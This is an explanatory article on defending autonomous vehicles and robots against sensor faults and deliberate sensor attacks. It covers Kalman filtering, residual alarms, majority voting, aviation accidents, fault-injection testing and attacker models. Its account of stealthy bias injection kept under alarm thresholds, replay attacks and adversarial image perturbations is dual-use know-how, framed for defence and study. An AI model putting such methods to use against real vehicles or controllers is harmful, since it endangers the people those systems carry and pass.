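# Defending autonomous systems against sensor attacks and against random sensor failure

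## How autonomous systems turn sensor readings into an estimate

Autonomous vehicles, robots and drones act on sensor readings, and a broken part or an attacker can cause the same wrong reading. A defence that works well against one of these causes may work poorly against the other.

An autonomous system's sensors provide echo times, pixel values and pulse counts, not direct access to its own position or that of a pedestrian ahead. Software uses these readings to estimate the *state*, which is the set of quantities the system needs in order to act, such as its own position and speed and those of the objects around it. Sensor attacks and random failures both cause harm by making this estimate wrong.

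### From sensing to control

Self-driving cars, ground robots and drones share one basic design, according to *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of sensor attacks by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025). Sensors supply raw data. Perception software finds objects and lanes in the data, while localization software works out where the vehicle is. Some systems also have a prediction module, which extrapolates the movement of nearby road users. Planning then chooses a path, and control converts it into steering, braking or motor commands.

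These modules run at different speeds. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a four-rotor drone. Its object detection runs about 30 times a second, its map updates twice a second, and its planner runs 10 times a second. Its flight controller runs 200 times a second, using inertial readings that may arrive 1,000 times a second. A wrong inertial reading can therefore reach the motors within about five milliseconds, long before the planner next runs.

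An error in one module can pass to the modules after it. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. But Zhang and colleagues stress that a disturbed reading matters only if its effect persists through the later modules and changes how the vehicle moves.

Some newer systems replace the whole chain with one neural network that maps sensor data directly to driving commands. Gammelli and colleagues argue that the functions of the old modules remain even where the boundaries between them blur. But such a network may contain no explicit estimate that an engineer could check a reading against, and most theory on sensor faults and attacks assumes that one exists.

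### What each sensor measures

GNSS is the general name for satellite navigation systems such as GPS. A GNSS receiver uses synchronized signals from at least four satellites to solve for four unknowns: its three position coordinates and the error of its own clock. Its position error does not build up over time, but tunnels, tall buildings and foliage block or degrade the signals.

An inertial measurement unit combines accelerometers, which measure acceleration, with gyroscopes, which measure the rate of turn. It needs no outside signal, but position estimates based on its readings drift over time. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) points out that software must integrate acceleration twice to get a position, but wheel speed only once. After one minute, a constant error of 0.01 m/s² in acceleration produces a position error of 18 metres, while a constant error of 0.01 m/s in wheel speed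 produces one of 60 centimetres.

Wheel encoders supply that wheel speed. They count how far a wheel or motor shaft has turned, usually from pulses of light through a slotted disc. Multiplying the rate of rotation by the wheel's radius gives a speed. *MarsLGPR* (2025), a paper on locating a Mars rover, averages the left and right wheel speeds to get forward speed, and divides their difference by the distance between the wheels to get how fast the rover is turning. Engineers often treat encoders as perfectly accurate because other errors are much larger. But if a wheel spins in place on ice, the inferred speed is wrong even when the encoder counts the turns correctly.

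The remaining sensors measure the system's surroundings. In the simplest model of a camera, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears in the image at x = f X/Z, where f is the focal length. A single image therefore gives the point's direction but not its distance, so a small object nearby and a large one farther off can produce the same picture. LiDAR finds distance by timing a laser pulse, using d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t the round-trip time. An error of one nanosecond in t shifts the distance by 15 centimetres. Radar uses radio echoes and measures both an object's distance and its speed. It keeps working in rain, fog and snow, which can degrade LiDAR, but its resolution is lower, according to the review *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025). *AD²* (2026) reports that metal returns a strong radar echo, while wood is almost transparent to radar.

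*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) reports a survey of practitioners and researchers in which 95% used LiDAR in their driving systems and 93% used cameras. About half used radar, and about half used GPS with inertial units.

### The model and the filter

Estimation theory describes all of this with two equations:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + v(k)

Here k counts time steps, x(k) is the state as a list of numbers, u(k) is the list of commands, and y(k) is the list of readings. The matrix A describes how the state changes over one step without commands, B describes how the commands change it, and C describes how the state determines the readings. For a robot in a corridor whose state is its position and speed, multiplying the state by A adds the speed times the step length to the position. If the robot's only sensor measures position, C is the row [1 0],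 which selects the position.

The term w(k) represents anything the motion model leaves out, such as a gust of wind, and v(k) is measurement noise. The standard treatment assumes that both average to zero, are independent, and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with covariances Q and R. A covariance matrix describes how widely each error spreads and how the errors vary together; for a single number, it reduces to the variance. These assumptions describe a sensor whose errors are random, not systematic or deliberate.

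Under these assumptions, the Kalman filter gives the estimate with the smallest average squared error. It stores an estimate x̂ and a covariance P, which measures the estimate's uncertainty, and updates both at every step by predicting and then correcting.

Prediction runs the motion model forward. The predicted state is x̄ = A x̂ + B u, with covariance P̄ = A P Aᵀ + Q, so the unmodelled disturbances add uncertainty. Then the readings arrive, and the filter computes the *residual*, the difference between what the sensors report and what the prediction implied they would report:

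r = y − C x̄

Many textbooks call this quantity the innovation. Its covariance, S = C P̄ Cᵀ + R, adds the uncertainty of the prediction to the noise of the sensors. The correction is then

x̂ = x̄ + K r, where K = P̄ Cᵀ S⁻¹

and the uncertainty shrinks to P = (I − K C) P̄, where I is the identity matrix. The matrix K is the *gain*. With one sensor that directly measures one quantity it is simply P̄/(P̄ + R), a number between 0 and 1. A noisy sensor pushes it towards 0, and the prediction stands almost unchanged; an uncertain prediction pushes it towards 1, and the estimate moves almost all the way to the reading.

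Real motion and sensors are rarely linear. The usual solution is the extended Kalman filter, which replaces A and C with the slopes of the true motion and sensor functions at the current estimate. It works well when those slopes change little across the range of uncertainty, but its estimate can diverge from the true state when they change a lot.

In the linear filter, the gain K depends on the assumed noise and the current uncertainty, but not on the reading, so a wildly wrong reading gets the same weight as an ordinary one. The filter therefore needs a separate test to catch bad readings. The common test computes rᵀ S⁻¹ r, the squared residual scaled by its expected spread. If the model is right, this number follows a chi-squared distribution. Software raises an alarm or discards the reading when the number exceeds a threshold. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control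 Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, use a similar test and set the threshold to keep false alarms below a chosen rate.

### A robot with three speed readings

Park, Ivanov and colleagues (2015), in *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults*, worked with the LandShark, an electric ground robot that can get its speed from a left wheel encoder, a right wheel encoder and GPS, each at least ten times a second. They drove it in straight lines at 1 m/s over grass, asphalt and snow, and found the smallest error bound for each sensor that covered every reading in four minutes of data. The bounds were 0.26 m/s for the left encoder, 0.32 m/s for the right and 0.48 m/s for GPS.

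Take round numbers of that order. The state is a single number, the forward speed. The robot holds a steady command, so A = 1 and the command term is zero, and C is a column of three ones because all three sources measure the same thing. The last estimate was 1.00 m/s with variance 0.008, and Q is 0.002. The prediction is therefore 1.00 m/s with variance 0.010, a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. Three readings come in:

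| Source | Noise variance | Reading (m/s) | Residual | Gain | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left encoder | 0.01 | 1.10 | +0.10 | 0.308 | +0.031 |
| Right encoder | 0.01 | 1.04 | +0.04 | 0.308 | +0.012 |
| GPS | 0.04 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.077 | −0.008 |

In this example, each source's gain is its share of the total precision, where precision is one divided by the variance. The prediction and the two encoders each have precision 100 and GPS has 25, for a total of 325. The corrections add up to +0.035, so the new estimate is 1.035 m/s. Its variance is 1/325, or about 0.003, and the standard deviation has fallen from 0.1 to 0.055 m/s.

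The alarm tests each source separately by dividing its squared residual by the residual's expected variance. That variance is 0.02 for an encoder (0.01 from the prediction plus 0.01 from the sensor) and 0.05 for GPS. The results are 0.5, 0.08 and 0.2. All three are below the threshold of 6.63, which a healthy source exceeds about once in a hundred readings, so no alarm goes off.

Suppose instead that the left wheel slips on snow and its encoder gives 1.80 m/s. The residual is 0.80, the test value is 32, and the alarm goes off. Without the test, the filter would have moved its estimate to 1.25 m/s. If the software drops the left encoder for this step and uses the rest, the estimate is 1.007 m/s. A milder slip that gives 1.30 m/s produces a test value of 4.5, so the reading passes and the estimate rises to 1.10 m/s. The threshold limits how large an error can get through in one step, but smaller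 errors still move the estimate.

### Fusion and redundancy

The correction step in the table is an example of *sensor fusion*, the combining of readings from several sensors or vehicles into one estimate. Fusion often joins sensors with different strengths. Radar measures distance well but sideways position poorly, and a camera does the reverse, so together they locate a car ahead better than either could alone. GNSS and wheel encoders also complement each other. The encoders keep the estimate updated while satellite reception is poor, and GNSS later corrects the drift that has built up.

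The LandShark's three speed sources are also *redundant*. They measure the same quantity, so software can compare them. Park, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) observe in *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults* that such overlap is common, since GPS, encoders and inertial units can all supply a speed. If two sources disagree by more than their noise allows, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. A third source can show which, as long as the other two aren't both wrong.

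Adding precisions is valid only if the sources' errors are independent, and two encoders on the same patch of snow may well slip together. If the filter treats two encoders with variance 0.01 as independent, it computes a combined variance of 0.005. If their errors are in fact identical, the second encoder adds no information and the true variance is still 0.01, so the filter is overconfident. Gammelli and colleagues describe a cautious rule for such cases, covariance intersection, which gives the two sources weights that sum to one instead of counting both in full. For these two encoders it returns 0.01. The rule does not understate uncertainty, whatever the hidden correlation, but it loses some accuracy when the sources are independent.

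### Faults, attacks and corrupted sensors

A wrong reading is a *fault* if nobody intended it and an *attack* if someone caused it on purpose, through the physical signal, the device or the data path. A sensor that gives wrong readings for either reason is a *corrupted sensor*.

Every reading contains some noise, so deciding which readings are wrong requires a threshold. In their 2015 paper, Park and colleagues call a measurement faulty when it differs from the true value by more than the sensor's error bound. With the LandShark's bounds, an error of 0.4 m/s is ordinary for GPS but faulty for either encoder. Because the definition depends only on the size of the error, it covers both deliberate and accidental errors. It also assumes nothing about how errors are distributed within the bound. In their 2017 paper, Park and colleagues defend that choice on security grounds, since an attacker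 could exploit a wrong assumption about the noise distribution.

A fault can occur even when the hardware works. The slipping wheel has a sound encoder, and a GPS receiver that loses its signal in a tunnel recovers at the exit. Timing errors can also cause faults. Gammelli and colleagues describe a radar measurement taken at 1.000 seconds that reaches the filter at 1.030 seconds. If the software uses the arrival time, a car moving at 30 m/s appears 90 centimetres out of place.

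An alarm does not always mean that a sensor is faulty or under attack. The residual is the difference between the readings and the predictions of a model of the whole machine, and *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) notes that the chi-squared test also responds to faults in the actuators and the controlled machinery. For example, a weak motor can trigger an alarm even when every sensor is working.

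In the equations, a corrupted sensor adds one more term:

y(k) = C x(k) + v(k) + e(k)

This line is the same whether e(k) comes from a fault or an attack. Teixeira and colleagues likewise use one vector in their model for both fault signals and attacks. If the left encoder gives 1.80 m/s, the residual is 0.80 and the test value is 32 whether snow or a person caused the error. The two cases differ at the next step, when e(k) is set either by the road surface or by someone who may know the threshold.

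## Random sensor failure and the defences built for it

If nobody chooses the error e(k), engineers can treat it as a matter of chance and calculate how often it will cause harm. The calculation needs a *threat model*, which is a statement of which errors can occur, how many at once, and what decides them. The usual threat model for random sensor faults has four assumptions:

1. Each sensor fails at a stable rate, which engineers can estimate from past failures.
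2. Sensors fail independently, so one failure does not make another more likely.
3. Faults do not depend on the system's plans or defences.
4. Faults take a known form.

Random sensor failures take a few known forms. A *bias* adds a constant to every reading, and a *drift* adds an error that grows with time. A *dropout* stops the readings, and a sensor with a *stuck value* repeats one old reading. Extra *noise* widens the scatter of the readings without shifting their average. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, observe that research on fault detection has concentrated on such structured faults.

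Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles* that road-vehicle standards treat broken equipment separately from equipment that cannot cope with its surroundings. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but fall short in some conditions, as a GNSS receiver does in a tunnel. The four assumptions suit worn-out electronics much better than tunnels or fog, because a circuit may well fail at a steady rate, whereas fog depends on the weather and degrades every camera on the vehicle at once.

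### Majority voting

Suppose three sensors measure the same quantity, and each has a probability p of 1 in 10,000 of failing in any given hour. A majority vote goes wrong only if at least two of them fail in the same hour. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p² = 3 × 10⁻⁸

or about three failures in 100 million hours. A single sensor would fail about 10,000 times in that period.

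Real readings are never exactly equal, so software often votes by taking the median. When the LandShark's left encoder slipped and gave 1.80 m/s, the other two sources gave 1.04 and 0.90 m/s. The median was 1.04 m/s, while the average was 1.25 m/s. A single wrong reading, however large, cannot move the median of three outside the range of the two correct ones.

The calculation assumes that all three sensors work at the start of each hour. On a ten-hour flight without repairs, each sensor's chance of failing rises to about 1 in 1,000, and the chance of losing the majority rises to 3 in a million. That averages 3 in 10 million per hour, ten times the hourly figure above.

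According to Zhao and colleagues, all such consistency checks are based on the premise that wrong measurements are rare and correct ones tend to agree. Voting software therefore treats the minority as faulty. If two of three sensors fail in the same direction, it will reject the good one.

### Common-cause failure

The step from p to p² is valid only if the sensors fail independently. A *common-cause failure* is one event that makes several sensors fail together, such as a power cut, a software bug or a patch of snow. Reliability engineers often model it with a single number, β, the fraction of each sensor's failures that it shares with the others. The probability of losing the majority then becomes roughly

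βp + 3((1 − β)p)²

With β = 5%, the shared term is 5 × 10⁻⁶, almost 200 times the independent term of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸. Voting still beats a single sensor, but by a factor of about 20 instead of more than 3,000.

Adding sensors of the same kind barely helps. Five sensors would lose their majority to independent failures only about once in 100 billion hours, but shared failures would still occur about five times in a million hours. Even a very small β matters. With three sensors at the failure rate used here, shared and independent failures are equally likely to cause a loss of majority when only one failure in about 3,300 is shared.

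A better remedy is to combine sensors that fail for different reasons, such as GPS and wheel encoders. But designers can rarely measure β directly, because shared failures are rare and the next one may have a cause that nobody has thought of.

### Setting the threshold of the chi-squared test

Voting needs several sensors that measure the same thing, but the chi-squared test on the filter's residual works even with one. The test compares the value z = rᵀS⁻¹r with a threshold α. Engineers choose α based on how many false alarms they can accept.

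With healthy sensors, the chi-squared distribution of z has m degrees of freedom, where m is the number of readings in r. Its average is m and its variance is 2m. The false-alarm rate A is the probability that a healthy z exceeds α. Murguia and Ruths solve this for the threshold:

α = 2P⁻¹(m/2, 1 − A)

Here P⁻¹ is the inverse of the regularized lower incomplete gamma function, which standard statistical software provides. For one LandShark encoder, whose residual had an expected variance of 0.02, the choices look like this at ten tests a second:

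| Accepted false-alarm rate | Average time between false alarms | Threshold | Largest residual that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 seconds | 6.63 | 0.36 m/s |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 seconds | 10.83 | 0.47 m/s |
| 1 in 36,000 | 1 hour | 17.6 | 0.59 m/s |

A robot that stops every ten seconds for a false alarm is of little use, so engineers have a strong reason to raise the threshold, but a higher threshold misses more faults. If a slip adds a bias of 0.30 m/s, the test catches it at the first step about a third of the time with a threshold of 6.63, but only about 2% of the time with a threshold of 17.6. Engineers can calculate these detection odds in advance only because they have assumed the form of the fault (assumption 4). Calculating the false-alarm rate requires the right noise model but no assumption about the fault.

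Small faults that last can still show up over time. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive steps:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + z(k) − b)

The software raises an alarm when S passes its own threshold. Murguia and Ruths prove that b must be larger than m to guarantee that the sum does not keep growing in a healthy system. With b = 2 and an alarm threshold of 20, the sum for a healthy encoder keeps falling back to zero because z averages 1. A bias of 0.30 m/s raises the average z to 5.5, which adds 3.5 to the sum per step and sets off the alarm after about six steps. This assumes that the filter's prediction hasn't moved towards the bad readings, which would shrink the residuals.

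### Integrity monitoring in GNSS

GNSS receivers use a similar test to check satellites against one another. A receiver needs four satellites, and any more provide redundancy, which *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (RAIM) uses to look for faulty signals. Engineers developed RAIM for aircraft, which usually have a clear view of the sky.

The receiver finds the position and clock error that best fit its measured distances to n satellites. It then squares the differences between the measured and fitted distances, adds them up and divides by the noise variance. With healthy satellites, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 4 degrees of freedom. With four satellites the fit is exact, so the receiver has no differences to test. A fifth satellite lets it detect a fault, and a sixth usually lets it find the faulty satellite by leaving out each one in turn and checking whether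 the rest agree.

For example, with six satellites, distance noise of 5 metres and an acceptable false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the threshold is 23.0, so the alarm goes off when the square root of the summed squares exceeds 24 metres. The position error can be larger than this because, depending on where the satellites are in the sky, a fault can shift the position a lot while barely changing the fit. Receivers therefore also compute a *protection level*, a bound that the position error should exceed only with a very small, specified probability. If the protection level is larger than the current operation allows, the receiver warns the user.

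Classic RAIM assumes that at most one satellite is faulty at a time, which is reasonable if satellites fail rarely and independently. Newer versions, called advanced RAIM, allow for several faults and include a common-cause term, like βp, for the probability that a whole constellation such as GPS or Galileo fails.

The single-fault assumption is much weaker on a city street, where tall buildings can reflect the signals of several satellites at once. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which reflected signals caused position errors of several metres to tens of metres. If the errors in several distances happen to fit the same wrong position, the differences stay small and RAIM raises no alarm.

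### One sensor: the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a notice from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. The flight-control software on the aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, included MCAS, a function that pushed the nose down when the *angle of attack* (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) appeared too high.

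The aircraft on Lion Air Flight 610 had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) says the official Indonesian report lists this among the contributing factors. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that investigators also found a badly calibrated replacement sensor on the aircraft.

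The aircraft had the same fault on the flight before the accident, from Denpasar to Jakarta. The official report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), describes how the stall warning stayed on throughout that flight and the aircraft repeatedly pitched down. The crew switched off the electric trim, which moves the horizontal tail, and adjusted the tail by hand for most of the trip. Afterwards the captain reported a warning light and airspeed and altitude readings that disagreed, but not the stall warning or the trim problem. An engineer flushed the air-pressure lines and released the aircraft.

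The biased angle-of-attack sensor caused the airspeed and altitude disagreement messages even though the pressure sensors were healthy, because the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct their pressure readings. The troubleshooting procedures for those two messages did not require anyone to test the angle-of-attack sensor's value, and KNKT concluded that the procedures could not have solved the problem.

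This was mostly the kind of fault that the random model covers. It was a bias in one sensor, and a comparison with the working sensor on the other side would have revealed it. The assumption of a stable failure rate (assumption 1) fits less well. A badly calibrated sensor is wrong on every flight until someone finds the problem, so an average hourly rate is little help in predicting whether the sensor will be wrong on the next flight.

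A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, as SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records. A wrong angle-of-attack reading had again triggered MCAS. In its review of the aircraft, the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2021) listed the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second.

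Boeing's redesign compares both sensors and activates MCAS only if they agree, according to Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*. Two sensors are enough because the pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, but a system that must keep using the measurement needs a third source.

### Three sensors in the same ice: Air France 447

The Airbus A330 had the redundancy that MCAS lacked. It measured airspeed with three Pitot probes, tubes that face the oncoming air and sense its pressure. Each probe fed a separate computing channel, and three independent computers controlled the probe heating. The official report on Air France Flight 447, BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), also states that the flight-control computers normally used the median of the three speeds. If one speed differed too much from the other two, they rejected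 it and averaged the remaining two. If those two then disagreed, the computers rejected both and switched to a control mode with fewer protections.

All three probes were in the same air. At high altitude, ice crystals can enter a probe faster than its heater can melt them, and the measured pressure drops. In BEA's worked example, a blockage reduces the indicated airspeed from 272 knots to 97. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two.

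On 1 June 2009, the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 became inconsistent over the Atlantic, probably because of ice crystals. The autopilot disconnected, and the copilots' control inputs then destabilized the aircraft, which stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the first bad readings. All 228 people on board died. BEA, the French accident investigation agency, found that the crew had not connected the loss of airspeed readings with the right procedure and had not recognized the stall.

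The software had therefore detected the bad readings and stopped relying on them. But the standby instrument also used the third probe, so the crew had no airspeed measurement that was safe from the ice. The voting rules did include one check that worked even when all three readings matched. The computers switched modes if the chosen speed fell by more than 30 knots in a second. Such a check can catch a shared fault that appears suddenly, but not one that develops slowly.

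The weakness was already known. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, work to modify the probes began two days before the crash, and Europe's aviation regulator had analysed earlier icing events and decided not to require the change.

The accident also shows how an unstable failure rate (assumption 1) can undermine independence (assumption 2). Suppose, for illustration, that an aircraft spends one hour in a thousand among ice crystals, and that each probe has a 10% chance of failing in such an hour and no chance of failing at other times. Each probe's average failure rate is still 1 in 10,000 per hour. But even if the probes fail independently within the icy hour, the chance that at least two fail together is 2.8 in 100,000 per hour, more than 900 times the figure for a steady rate.

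### Injected faults in a driving system

Self-driving cars combine different kinds of sensors, which should make shared failures less likely. Tian, Ding and colleagues, in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), tested this in Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu that fuses camera and LiDAR data. Their tool, FADE, simulates 16 types of camera fault and 8 types of LiDAR fault, from dust and cracked lenses to a LiDAR knocked out of position.

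The researchers generated 100 traffic scenarios for each fault and repeated the experiment ten times. FADE ran every scenario with and without the fault, and counted a safety violation only if the car drove safely without the fault. Violations included collisions, running a red light, blocking other road users and failing to reach the destination. To find versions of each fault that caused violations, a genetic algorithm repeatedly varied and recombined the most harmful settings found so far.

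Camera faults caused between 0.2 violations per 100 scenarios, for mist, and 34.2, for a broken lens. LiDAR faults caused between 51 and 95. The contrast is sharpest when the same thing happens to each sensor:

| Fault | Violations, camera | Violations, LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted | 0.6 | 95 |
| Sensor shifted | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

Apollo could evidently use LiDAR to make up for a misaligned camera, but could not use the camera to make up for misaligned LiDAR. Two sensors of different kinds therefore cannot each back up the other if the software depends on one of them for distance. Strong light caused more violations when it affected both sensors at once than when it affected either one alone.

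Tian and colleagues conclude that Apollo tolerates LiDAR ageing to some extent, because lost beams and circuit noise caused fewer violations than other LiDAR faults. This conclusion seems generous, since those faults still caused 60.8 and 51 violations. They also suggest that the system can adapt as a sensor slowly degrades, but short simulated drives cannot test that.

The team then tried to reproduce a sample of the violations with a real vehicle, using cardboard boxes in place of cars and pedestrians. They succeeded in about 60% of cases for camera faults, 80% for LiDAR faults and 92% for strong light on both sensors. They chose faults that had caused many violations in simulation, so these percentages show that the simulated failures were realistic, not how often they occur on the road.

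The violation counts are not failure rates either, because the genetic algorithm searched for harmful settings, whereas faults caused by wear and weather are not selected for harm. When Tian and colleagues replaced the algorithm with the same number of random settings, every type of LiDAR fault still caused violations, but considerably fewer.

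## What changes when an attacker chooses the errors

Tian and colleagues used simulation to search for harmful versions of each fault. An attacker can run the same kind of search against a real vehicle, which undermines all four assumptions of the random-fault model.

### The four assumptions under attack

Attacks have no stable rate (assumption 1), because they depend on people's decisions and can become more common overnight. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S* cites figures from IATA, the airlines' trade association, showing that satellite-signal losses per 1,000 flights rose 65% between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024. Most interference occurs around conflict zones, so even an up-to-date global average would understate the risk for an airline that flies near one.

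Majority voting relies on sensors failing independently (assumption 2), but an attacker can coordinate the errors in two sensors. If both LandShark encoders give 1.80 m/s while GPS correctly gives 1.00 m/s, the median is 1.80 m/s and the voting software rejects the GPS reading. Corrupting two sensors may take more effort than corrupting one, but if both send their data over the same cable, corrupting the second may take almost no extra effort.

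Faults that do not depend on the system's plans or defences (assumption 3) mostly occur when they do little harm. Suppose a brief gap in a car's radar data would cause a collision during only one second of each hour of driving, and such gaps occur at random once in 10,000 hours. A gap then begins during the dangerous second about once in 36 million hours. An attacker who can watch the road needs to cause only one gap, timed to that second. An attacker who knows the alarm threshold can also keep each error just small enough not to trigger the alarm.

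Assumption 4, that faults take a known form, made it possible to calculate the odds of detecting a bias of 0.30 m/s. But an attack can take any form that the attacker's access allows, including an imitation of healthy data. For example, software can detect a stuck sensor because its readings lack the usual noise, but an attacker can include that noise by replaying a minute of recorded readings.

Natural faults can also break some of these assumptions, although only an attacker makes the errors depend on the defence. The ice crystals on Air France 447 broke the first two. A fault can even depend on the system's plans, since a wheel is more likely to slip when the robot brakes.

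### What the attacker knows, reads and changes

A threat model for attacks has to describe the attacker. Teixeira and colleagues do this with three quantities that together form what they call the attack space.

The attacker's *model knowledge* is K = {P̂, F̂, D̂}, where P̂ is the attacker's model of the physical machine, F̂ of its controller and D̂ of its alarm. Any of these may be approximate or missing. *Disclosure resources* are the sensor and command channels the attacker can read, and I(k) is all the data gathered from them up to step k. *Disruption resources* are the channels the attacker can change, plus any direct physical access to the machine.

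The attack itself is a policy, a rule that turns knowledge and data into action:

a(k) = g(K, I(k))

The vector a(k) contains everything the attacker adds to the system at step k. For sensor data, the corrupted readings are

ỹ(k) = y(k) + Γ b(k)

where Γ is a matrix of zeros and ones that marks which sensors the attacker can change, and b(k) holds the numbers added to them. The product Γ b(k) is therefore the error term e(k).

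Suppose an attacker can change only the LandShark's left encoder. Then Γ is the column (1, 0, 0) and b(k) is a single number. Without knowledge of the system or access to its data, the attacker can only follow a fixed schedule, such as adding 0.3 m/s from noon onwards. An attacker who can read the robot's speed can wait until it is moving fast. One who also knows the filter and its threshold can work out the largest error that will go undetected at each step. A fault may depend on the road or the weather, but nobody chooses it using knowledge of the design.

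Teixeira and colleagues give the attacker a goal and a constraint. The goal is to push the state out of a *safe set*, the range of states in which the machine comes to no harm. The constraint is to keep the residual below the alarm threshold at every step, which makes the attack *stealthy*. Common attacks need very different resources:

| Attack | Model knowledge | Channels read | Channels changed |
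|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service: stop data from arriving | None | None | Any the attacker can block |
| Replay: record data and play it back later | None | Some or all | Only those recorded |
| Bias injection: add a constant error, introduced gradually | Limited | None | Some |
| Covert: change the commands and remove the effects from the readings | Complete | All | All, including commands |

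Denial of service is easy to notice, but engineers may blame it on a poor connection. Many controllers replace missing data with the last value received, so a blocked sensor looks like a stuck one.

A replay attack usually hides another attack. Teixeira and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers pumped water out of an irrigation system while corrupting its water-level readings. They also cite Stuxnet, malware that recorded and manipulated data in an industrial control system. An attacker who controls every sensor can replay old readings without a model of the machine. If the attacker controls only some of the sensors, the others still respond to what the machine is really doing, and the attacker may need a model to keep the two sets of readings consistent. Redundant sensors therefore make a replay attack harder, even when they cannot rule it out.

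Even a simple attack such as bias injection can do harm. The attacker has no access to live data and only limited knowledge of the machine. Teixeira and colleagues staged four attack scenarios on a wirelessly controlled laboratory system of four water tanks and found that a bias introduced slowly enough could escape detection.

The model is best suited to attacks on the data path, where an attacker with access to a channel can add any number to it. Someone who shines a light at a camera has much coarser control, because the optics and the software determine how the light changes the image. The model overstates the precision of such attacks, which is safe for the defender but could lead to an unnecessarily expensive defence.

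### Outsiders, insiders and adaptive attackers

An *outsider* has no valid credentials for the system's network. Cryptographic authentication can stop an outsider from posing as a sensor or another vehicle, but the outsider can still send a false radio or light signal to a real sensor, which will then authenticate the wrong reading.

An *insider* is a compromised member of the network that holds valid credentials, so cryptography does not exclude it. For example, a car in a convoy can send its neighbours false positions signed with genuine keys.

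An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and shapes the attack around it. The term describes the attacker's knowledge, whereas "insider" and "outsider" describe access, so an outsider can be adaptive and an insider may know nothing about the alarm. Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies*, assume an attacker who knows every parameter of their filters and detector but cannot reach every communication channel. Assuming full knowledge but limited access is sensible, because a design is hard to keep secret once thousands of people own the product. Experiments with a fixed set of attacks are much weaker evidence, since they test a defence only against attackers who don't respond to it.

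### Chosen errors and random noise

A linear classifier shows how much an attacker can gain by choosing the error. Suppose software decides whether an image contains a stop sign by computing the score

s(x) = wᵀx + c

where x lists the brightness of d pixels, w gives each pixel a weight, and c is a constant. A positive score means "stop sign". An error r in the image changes the score by wᵀr, so to flip the decision it must cancel s(x).

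The smallest error that does this points directly against w. Its length is

D = |s(x)| / ‖w‖

which is the distance from the image to the decision boundary.

Random noise has the form t v, where v is a random unit vector and t is the size of the noise. It changes the score by t‖w‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between v and w. The noise flips the decision when t reaches D/|cos θ|, if v and −v are counted as the same direction.

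To find the typical value of cos θ, choose coordinates so that the first axis lies along w. Then cos θ is the first component of v. The squares of all d components add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The typical size of cos θ is therefore 1/√d, and the noise must have a size of about

√d × D

Random noise must be about 100 times larger than the worst-case change to flip the decision on an image of 10,000 pixels, because random changes mostly cancel out while the attacker's all push the score the same way. If D is 50 grey levels and all the weights have the same size, an attacker can flip the decision by changing every pixel by half a grey level, which nobody would see. Random noise would have to change each pixel by about 50 levels out of 255.

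The factor varies with the random direction. In half of all directions, the noise must exceed about 1.5√d times D, and in 95% of them it must exceed about 0.5√d times D.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to chosen changes in linear and quadratic classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a more general result that also covers attackers with limited choice. If an attacker can combine only m randomly selected directions in a d-dimensional input, the smallest successful error is about √(d/m) times D, the smallest successful error for an attacker with free choice. In 10,000 dimensions, this factor is 100 for one random direction and 10 for 100 directions, so control over 1% of the dimensions gives the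 attacker much of the advantage of free choice.

Deep networks have curved decision boundaries, and the proof covers them only if the curvature is small. For a single random direction in 10,000 dimensions, the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side must have a radius of at least 50,000 times D, so the boundary must be almost flat near the image.

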